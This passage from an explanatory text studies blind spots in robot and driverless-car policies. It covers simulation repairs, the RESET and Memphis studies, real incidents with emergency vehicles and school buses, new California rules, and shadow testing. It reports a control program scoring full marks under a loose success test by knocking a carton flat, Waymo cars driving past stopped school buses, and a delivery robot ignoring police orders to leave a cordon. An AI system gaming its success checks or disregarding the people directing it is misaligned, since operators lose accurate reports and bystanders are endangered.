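where J now stands for the total reward in a simulator with settings ξ. Liu and David distinguish visual randomisation, which changes things such as textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomisation, which changes physical properties. One of their examples is a robot hand whose simulated training varied the size, mass and friction of objects, and whose policy then worked on the physical hand.

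For the delivery robot, friction is a good property to vary in simulation. A robot that brakes with locked wheels at speed v needs a distance of v² / (2μg) to stop, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. At 1.5 metres per second, that is 13 centimetres on a dry pavement with μ = 0.9 and 38 centimetres on a slippery one with μ = 0.3. If friction in the virtual town varies across this range, the robot can learn to brake early enough for wet leaves, even though nobody measured the friction of any particular street.

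The list ξ doesn't include the siren, so the siren's feature stays at 0 in every randomised town and its weight never changes. Jiang and colleagues point out that this limit applies even to ordinary physics, because engineers can't identify and vary every relevant parameter.

Randomisation can even make the blind spot harder to detect. Suppose engineers play random noises in the virtual town so that street noise won't confuse the robot. Some of these noises activate the siren feature, but going still earns +1 every time. Training then drives the siren weight to 0 because the sound doesn't affect the reward. Five copies of the policy that started with different siren weights might otherwise have disagreed when they heard a real siren, but now they would all learn to ignore it. The same could happen with flashing blue lights if engineers randomised them along with the rest of the lighting.

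Once someone has identified the siren as the problem, engineers can add ambulances to the simulated town, penalise the robot for blocking them, and vary their distance, speed and loudness. The robot can then practise thousands of encounters that would take years to occur on real streets.

### RESET and the effect of a wrong world

Engineers can build a simulator from a recording of the real place instead of by hand. *RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this from a single demonstration. A person has a two-armed robot do a task once, such as putting an apple in a bowl. An AI coding program then uses the first colour and depth image to build 3D models of the objects and place them in a physics simulator. The test for success is based on the final state, and a person confirms the test.

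Sun and colleagues criticise earlier systems, including RialTo and Re3Sim, for training in a rebuilt scene without first checking it. To check theirs, they replay the recorded joint movements in the simulator, test whether the virtual gripper picks up the same objects, and compare the objects' outlines with those in the recording. A coding program then writes a control program for the robot and revises it based on where it fails in simulation. A revision replaces the old version only if it does better on a separate set of object positions.

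Across eight tasks, the final programs succeeded in 97% of simulated tests with new object positions, compared with 27% for programs written without practice. On the physical robot that had given the demonstrations, they succeeded in 73 of 80 trials. Three other robots practised in the same rebuilt worlds without demonstrations of their own, and all four robots together succeeded in 223 of 280 trials. The weakest was a humanoid, which succeeded in 13 of 40. Its base shifts when its arms move, and the rebuilt worlds did not model this movement.

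To find out which simulator errors matter, the group introduced defects into the reconstructed simulations one at a time. They then ran policies trained in the correct version in the defective ones, and counted a policy as broken if it succeeded in at most half of the tests.

| Defect in the simulated world | Programs that broke | Worlds that the check flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
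| Objects 10–20% too small | 1 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Objects 10–20% too large | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Table 2 cm too low | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Camera shifted | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Friction at 0.3 times its value | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Mass at 3 times its value | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The check flagged 13 of the 16 cases in which a geometric error broke a program, but it could not detect errors in mass or friction. Practice with randomised mass and friction partly made up for this. It raised success with triple mass from 10% to 100% on a task involving a mug and a box, but a drawer with triple mass still did not open.

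In a second experiment, programs practised in an inaccurate simulation and were then tested in the correct one. Most did about as well as if they had practised in the correct simulation, because their revisions used what the robot perceived, such as the height of a cup's rim, rather than fixed positions. The exception was stacking cups. With the simulated table 2 centimetres too low, the first version of the program happened to release the cup at the right height and succeeded in 98% of practice runs. The error in the simulator masked the program's flaw, so the program hardly changed during practice and succeeded in only 18% to 20% of tests in the correct simulation. After practice in the correct simulation, it reached 96%.

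The test for success can also hide a gap. When Sun and colleagues described the goal of a lifting task loosely, as a carton on a box, a program that knocked the carton flat scored 100%, but it scored 0% under a test that required the carton to stand upright, as in the demonstration.

All the defects in these experiments were wrong values for something the simulator already had, rather than missing objects or events. If the group's check were applied to the crossing, it would probably not reveal that the simulator lacked a siren. Suppose a person steers the robot to the kerb, waits there for an ambulance that never comes into view, and then crosses. Engineers rebuild the street from the video and replay the recorded movements. The virtual robot waits and crosses just as the real one did, and every outline matches, because the replay copies the pause whether or not the simulator includes the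 siren that caused it.

A recording of a quiet crossing is even less useful, because the simulator built from it will be quiet too. Recordings help most after engineers have found a blind spot, when they can rebuild in simulation the street where a siren stopped the robot and vary the encounter.

### Worlds that a model makes up

A generative world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how scenes develop, then produces new ones in response to an agent's actions. For driving, it might take a picture of a street and the instruction "an ambulance approaches from the left" and generate the next ten seconds of video. This makes rare scenes easy to produce, and nobody has to program an ambulance's shape or movement.

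Because such a model learns from recordings rather than from an engineer's list, it could also produce a danger that nobody thought of. But if it generates scenes as often as they occur in its data, a siren that sounds on one visit in 10,000 will be just as rare in the generated world. To make sirens more common, someone has to think of them and request them. A model trained on silent video can't generate the sound at all. The training program also needs a reward that counts blocking ambulances as a failure, or the robot will practise blocking them.

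Another problem is knowing whether the invented parts of a simulator are true. Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, faced this problem in a simulator for software agents. They had GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model, direct two human workers in Cairo over chat for five shifts. Its task was to have them make as many USB desk lamps as possible with 7,000 Egyptian pounds, and they finished two. Ahmed and Khalil then used the messages and receipts to build a simulated version in which another copy of the model plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city. That copy must follow a file of facts that the workers observed. For things they did not observe, such as another shop's stock, the program draws values from plausible ranges, a form of domain randomisation.

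In a simulation of the first two shifts, Sol averaged 1.0 lamp per trial, and 9.2 with a page of advice on where to buy parts and who could wire them. It repeated several mistakes it had made in Cairo, such as buying too few lamp stands. Ahmed and Khalil acknowledge that this resemblance is partly built in, because stands are scarce in the simulator for the same reason they were scarce in Cairo.

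A separate model audited every trial, but it could check the simulator only against the file of facts. In the real shifts, technicians missed three of five promised times. In Sol's simulated trials, the technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of theirs, because the file described only one technician, across the city, as unreliable. The audits didn't flag this because each simulated technician behaved as the file described. Comparing the simulated delay rate with the real one exposed the error, which was possible only because somebody had counted the real delays.

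Ahmed and Khalil call a mistake about a situation the workers never met a "coverage error", and write that none of their checks measures it. They also have no evidence that a model's score in Memphis predicts how well it would manage real workers. The study covers one task in one city, so it can't show how common such errors are. But a street simulator built from a robot's logs would have the same problem in places the robot had never been.

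### Choosing and combining repairs

The ratings of risk in this table are a judgement about the delivery robot, not measurements.

| Repair | Data needed | Risk during collection | Can it reveal a gap nobody has named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger in its original form | Expert labels for all the states the policy reaches | High, because the policy acts without protection | Yes, if the danger occurs and the expert notices it |
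| Human takeovers | Supervised runs on real streets | Moderate, and higher if the supervisor reacts late | Yes, under the same conditions |
| Domain randomisation | A list of quantities and their ranges | None on the street | No |
| Simulator rebuilt from recordings | At least one recording of each scene | Low if a person drives | Only if the recording and the rebuilt scene both contain it |
| Generative world model | A large collection of recordings | None beyond making the recordings | Possibly, if someone examines what it generates |

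Only the methods in the first two rows put a person who perceives the danger next to a robot about to make the mistake. They are also the slowest and riskiest ways to collect thousands of examples, so it makes sense to use people to discover the gap and simulation for most of the practice. For the robot at the crossing, engineers would connect a microphone after the first corrections, add sirens to the virtual town, retrain the robot there, and return it to the street, where a supervisor would correct the remaining mistakes. Jiang and colleagues' results support this division. Their combination of simulated training and a limited number of corrections averaged 81%, while the best policy trained only on real demonstrations averaged 23%.

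### Updating the map after a repair

A repair also makes the blind-spot map out of date, because its labels describe the old policy's actions. If the logs contain everything the new policy needs, engineers can reuse the demonstrations by running the new policy on the recorded observations and comparing its actions with what the person did.

Corrections are harder to reuse than demonstrations because each label, whether "acceptable" or "unacceptable," applies only to the action the robot took. If a supervisor did nothing when the old policy went ahead, that action is labeled "acceptable," but engineers can't tell from the label whether waiting, which the new policy would do, was acceptable too. If the supervisor took over, their movements can serve as a short demonstration.

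Adding a sensor causes a larger loss because the old logs contain no data from it. A microphone, for example, splits "clear crossing" into one observation with a siren and one without. Engineers can guess that a siren was sounding when the demonstrator waited, but they can't recover what the microphone would have picked up. They have to record new visits to find out whether the repaired robot detects the siren in time, and whether it now also stops for car alarms.

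## Sirens, emergency scenes and shadow testing on real streets

Companies that run driverless vehicles today have not forgotten about sirens, as the delivery robot's makers did. An article in The Robot Report on how Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox uses simulation gives a speeding emergency vehicle as an example of the rare events that developers try to prepare for. But driverless cars still get in the way of ambulances and fire engines. In July, NHTSA (2026), the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote an open letter to developers about what its press release calls a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. The published cases have several causes, only one of which is content missing from a simulator.

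### Hearing and seeing an ambulance

Microphones are the obvious way to detect a siren around a corner, and some driverless cars carry several of them. Two microphones pick up the same sound at slightly different times, and the delay indicates its direction. If they are a distance d apart, and θ is the angle between the line joining them and the direction of the siren, the delay is

τ = d cos θ / c,

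where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. With one microphone at the front of a car and another 1.5 metres behind it, a siren straight ahead gives a delay of 4.4 milliseconds and a siren directly to the side gives none. A delay of 2.2 milliseconds means an angle of 60 degrees, but that could be to the left or the right, so the car needs a third microphone off the line.

Buildings make this less reliable. Much of the sound from a hidden ambulance reaches the car after bouncing off walls, so the delay may give the direction of a wall or the mouth of a side street instead of the ambulance. The software may then detect a siren some time before it can locate the ambulance.

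A slow robot also needs to hear the siren early. Suppose a road is w metres wide, the robot crosses at speed v, the ambulance approaches at speed u, and the software takes t seconds to recognise a siren. To keep the road clear, the robot has to pick up the siren when the ambulance is at least

u (w / v + t)

metres away. With a road of 10 metres, a robot at 1.5 metres per second, an ambulance at 15 metres per second and one second for recognition, that is 115 metres. Even in open air, a siren is about 21 decibels quieter at that distance than at 10 metres.

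To detect flashing lights on camera, software has to compare several frames. If a lamp flashes twice a second and the camera takes a picture every half second, every picture may show the lamp when it is dark. Avride's cloud watcher, which gets a snapshot every few seconds, could recognise a fire engine by its shape but not by the rhythm of its lights.

Remote staff are the third safeguard. In 2022, Serve Robotics required a person to monitor and assist its sidewalk delivery robots at every intersection, according to TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn’t have* (2022). A remote helper can hear a siren only if the robot transmits sound. After an investigation of driverless-car companies, Senator Markey's office (2026) told NHTSA that the companies' standards and qualifications for remote assistants vary widely.

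Most of the failures in NHTSA's letter involved cues visible to a camera rather than sounds. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that cars drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called the inability to detect such situations and respond properly a "functional insufficiency". That phrase covers both perception and planning, and a developer has to know which one failed before it can fix the problem.

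### Driving on past a school bus

The best-documented planning failure involves school buses. When a US school bus stops for children, its red lights flash, a stop arm swings out, and drivers have to wait. In autumn 2025, robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this problem before the predictions it used were changed.

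On this account, the car had detected the bus, since it was already yielding, so the failure doesn't fit the definition of a blind spot. Comparing the car with a human driver could still have exposed the failure, because a law-abiding driver would have stayed stopped when the software planned to go.

The failure was rare for the distance driven. Waymo knew of 12 related citations over about seven weeks and of no collisions. When NHTSA opened its investigation that October, it said the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. That makes about one citation per 1.2 million miles, though the cars must also have passed buses without being cited. At that citation rate, a 50,000-mile test would have had about a 4% chance of producing even one.

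Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November 2025, but violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of them. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash, and the board had not yet determined the probable cause when it published this preliminary account.

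The earlier rule for when to ask assumed a human who always gives the right answer. If the answer leads to an error with probability h, asking is worth V − k − hC instead of V − k, and the agent should ask only when

(q − h) C > k.

Here q is still the probability that the agent errs on its own, C is the loss from an error, and k is the loss from asking. If the agent would have stayed behind the bus anyway, q is close to zero and asking can only do harm. It is unclear from the preliminary account what the Waymo would have done without an answer.

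On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing came after Waymo had reported the fix complete. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### Closed lanes and a rolling roadblock

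Waymo has also struggled to fix how its cars behave around roadworks. It recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 because their software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco.

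The next day, Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on another freeway, holding back traffic so that debris could be cleared. A driverless Waymo tried to get round them. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, several officers blocked it with their vehicles, after which it stayed behind them with the other traffic.

The June recall points to poor perception as the cause of the earlier construction-zone incidents. The cause of the November incidents is not public. In the traffic break, the software may have detected the patrol cars correctly but treated them as slow vehicles, which it is normally right to overtake. The video can't confirm this, because it shows only what the car did. If this is what happened, engineers would want to know whether their simulator had ever included a traffic break.

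### Delivery robots and the people who steer them

In June 2026, a DoorDash delivery robot called Dot approached a house in Chandler, Arizona, where a SWAT team was setting off flash-bang explosives. NBC News' *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026) reports that police ordered it to turn round and a DoorDash technician eventually took it away. Natalie Moritz, writing for the legal website FindLaw, says the robot did not follow repeated commands to leave the secured area. She quotes DoorDash's reply that it "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely.

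Both accounts can be true. Stopping is a sensible fallback in front of a child or a fallen branch, but inside a police cordon the robot needed to leave. This is a guess, but DoorDash's tests may count any robot that stands still as safe. If they do, the robot would have passed them, which would be an example of the objective gap described in *Physical AI*. DoorDash's statement explains why the robot waited, but not why it entered the scene or whether it recognised a police operation.

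Two delivery robots hit bus shelters in Chicago within three days in March 2026. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) includes different explanations from their makers. Serve's robot went through a glass panel. Ali Kashani, the company's chief executive, said that three sensors had failed at the same time and that the glass was hard to see in the robot's video. He called the simultaneous failure unusual because one sensor usually catches what another misses.

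How often several sensors miss the same obstacle depends on why they fail. If each of three sensors misses 1% of obstacles, and the misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle once in a million times. If the misses always share a cause, such as very clear glass, all three miss the same 1% of obstacles. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that the light and reflections were to blame. He said that glass covered in winter dirt is easier to detect than glass that rain has washed clean.

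Serve responded by making its robots slow down near bus shelters. This works much like a blind-spot map, because the robot may not detect the glass but can detect when it is near a shelter. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is working on a more direct fix, an ultrasonic sensor that would detect clear glass by sound.

Coco Robotics, whose robot hit the other shelter, said its sensors had not malfunctioned. Dull weather had made the glass hard to detect, and a remote operator had steered the robot around a post and through the shelter. The company gave its operators more training and told them never to drive through a shelter, even if the way looks clear.

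An operator also caused the best-known incident of this type. In 2022, a Serve robot rolled under police tape outside Hollywood High School in Los Angeles, where police were responding to a suspected shooting. TechCrunch reports that a remote operator had taken control at the intersection, as company policy required, and had paused at the tape. When bystanders lifted it and seemed to wave the robot through, the operator drove on. Kashani said that the robot would never have crossed on its own and that "the robot did the right thing; it stopped". But by the company's account the operator was already in control, so the incident doesn't show what the software would have done.

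The clearest example of missing content was harmless. Serve co-founder MJ Burk Chun described a robot that froze in front of a pet baby goat in Los Angeles, in a talk reported by Lichtenberg (2025) in *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares*. The robot's sensors could identify a pedestrian, but its training data had not prepared it for a goat.

### Rules for emergency scenes

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. Some took effect at once and others are being phased in. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that concern emergencies:

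- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits by electronic message. Companies then have two minutes to direct their vehicles out of it, and no others may enter.
- First responders must have access to a manual override, and companies must update their plans for dealing with them every year.
- Police can send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its vehicles commits a moving violation.

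The rules also implement a state law, AB 1777. An amended version of the bill (California Legislature, *Bill Text*) required companies to have an emergency telephone line and a two-way voice device in every vehicle by 1 July 2026.

With an electronic exclusion zone, someone who knows about an emergency scene tells the company, so the car doesn't have to recognise it. This suits a police standoff or a large fire, which stays in one place for hours. It helps little with a moving ambulance, which covers 1.8 kilometres in two minutes at 15 metres per second, so the car still needs its own sensors to detect a siren at a crossing. Rules for cars may also not apply to sidewalk robots. Chicago's robots operate under a city pilot programme that ends in May 2027 unless the city council renews it.

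The notices may have a limited effect. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Philip Koopman, who researches driverless car safety, says that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, though he sees some validity in the argument that keeping score is enough. The DMV has stronger powers, and on 11 November 2026, after the two freeway incidents, it barred driverless Waymos from all California freeways. A DMV spokesman called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo stressed that the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show, among other things, that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency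 vehicles.

At the federal level, NHTSA's letter is a call to action rather than a rule. In it, the agency asked developers to present solutions by the end of July. Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", as quoted in The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

### How shadow testing works

Developers would prefer to find such failures before their software controls a vehicle. In shadow testing, the software runs silently while a human drives:

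1. A person drives a car that has the same sensors as the driverless version.
2. The software receives the live sensor data and plans a path several times a second, but has no control over the steering or the brakes.
3. A program compares each plan with what the driver did over the next few seconds, and saves a recording if the two differ by more than a set amount.
4. Reviewers sort the recordings into software errors, driver errors and harmless differences.
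5. Engineers turn the software errors into simulated scenarios, vary them, and test every new version of the software on them.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when an ambulance comes up behind it. The driver brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared and covers 18.75 metres in the next three seconds. The software ignores the ambulance and plans to cover 30 metres. If the program saves a recording when the two distances differ by more than 3 metres, it saves this one, because they differ by 11.25 metres. It saves nothing when a driver merely prefers to go half a metre per second slower than the software, because the difference over three seconds is only 1.5 metres.

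Zoox has told The Robot Report about a closely related process. Its robotaxis have no steering wheel, so it also runs test cars with the same sensor arrangement and a safety driver. According to Qi Hommes, who directs system design at Zoox, anything unexpected on these drives is used to build simulated scenarios, which her team then varies extensively. The process starts from an event that surprised somebody rather than from a logged disagreement with a silent policy, but the later steps are the same.

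Shadow testing is a demonstration as Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the term, and every saved recording is an action mismatch. Their 2019 method automatically attributes each mismatch to either the agent or the human, and uses the results to decide who should act. In shadow testing, reviewers make that judgement and produce a list of problems for engineers to fix. They can also ask the driver about a stop that nothing in the car's data explains, which the 2019 method can't do.

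Suppose 100 cars drive eight hours a day and each saves a recording every ten minutes. Reviewing those 4,800 daily recordings at two minutes each would keep 20 people busy full time. If one recording in 200 shows a real error, they would find 24 errors a day. These numbers are invented, and developers publish little about the real ones. Hommes calls sorting failures "pretty intense" even in Zoox's simulations, where a pedestrian may appear out of nowhere and cause a collision that could not happen on a street. Zoox now uses AI to pick out the relevant cases.

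The table estimates what shadow testing would have revealed in some of the incidents above. The last column is inferred from how the method works.

| Incident | Likely cause | Probable result of a silent comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Waymos pass school buses, autumn 2025 | Planning, after a change in prediction | A clear mismatch, if the driver obeyed the law |
| Waymo passes a bus after a remote answer, January 2026 | Remote agent's wrong answer | Nothing, because the agent's answer is not part of the policy |
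| Waymos enter construction zones, spring 2026 | Perception | A mismatch when the driver follows the cones |
| DoorDash robot stays at a police scene | Response to police orders | A mismatch, if an operator turned round when told to |
| Serve robot breaks a bus shelter | Perception | A mismatch, if the operator could see the glass |
| Coco robot hits a bus shelter | Operator's judgement and poor visibility | A misleading example, because the human drove into the glass |
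| Serve robot crosses police tape, 2022 | Operator's judgement | A warning about the operator, if the software planned to wait |

### Doubts about a silent policy

A silent policy doesn't control the car, so each of its plans starts from where the human has driven, and small errors can't build up. Suppose the software always steers slightly too far left and drifts by 10 centimetres a second. A three-second plan would end 30 centimetres from the driver's path, which a reviewer would consider harmless. If the software drove on its own for 20 seconds, the car could be 2 metres off and in the next lane. Ross and colleagues found the same build-up of errors in imitation learning.

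Shadow testing also can't record how other people would have reacted to the software's plans. In the traffic break, a policy running silently might have planned to overtake the patrol cars. Because the car never carried out that plan, no officer would have swerved to block it, and the recording couldn't show whether the software would then have given way.

Developers can answer that they let the software act later, first in simulation and then on the road with a safety driver. California requires at least 50,000 miles of testing with a driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy light vehicles commercially. But simulation brings back the original problem. Yongjoon Lee, Zoox's director of simulation, concedes that a simulator is always an approximation and that its differences from reality can show up "in unexpected ways".

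Humans are also an unreliable standard. If the driver and the software make the same mistake, there is no mismatch and the program saves nothing. The Austin bus shows how easily that could happen, since five other vehicles drove past it. Before deciding on its recall, Waymo reviewed data on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Kashani concluded from the police tape incident that "people make a lot of mistakes" and that his company needed to rely more on AI. He has an obvious interest in that view, but the Coco crash supports his claim about human mistakes. Where the law is clear, engineers can reduce the problem by checking plans against the law as well as the driver, for example by flagging every plan to pass an extended stop arm.

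Good driving also differs between cities. Burk Chun says the cautious routing her company developed for fast Los Angeles intersections did not suit Miami Beach, where drivers cruise. Mismatches recorded in one city may therefore be weak evidence about another.

Even a large test fleet seldom encounters rare events. If 100 test cars each drove 1,000 miles a week, they would encounter a failure as frequent as the school-bus citations about once every 12 weeks, and one that occurs every 10 million miles about once every two years. Waymo's passenger fleet covers far more miles, but it has no human drivers and so provides no human driving for comparison. Zoox gets more out of each event by generating many variations of it, and creates other dangerous scenarios programmatically, but as with other generated scenes, someone has to encounter or imagine the first example.

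Finding a failure also doesn't guarantee a repair. In a letter about Tesla's driver-assistance software, Senator Markey's office (2026) reports that former employees who labelled the company's videos described repeated incidents, including cars that would not pull over for emergency vehicles. Waymo released fixes for known problems with school buses and construction zones, but violations of both kinds followed. For failures like these, recordings of human drivers are most useful for testing the repair. Waymo's August 2025 release changed the predictions that an existing feature relied on, so a developer in that position would need to run each new release on old recordings of drivers waiting behind school buses and check that the software still plans to wait.
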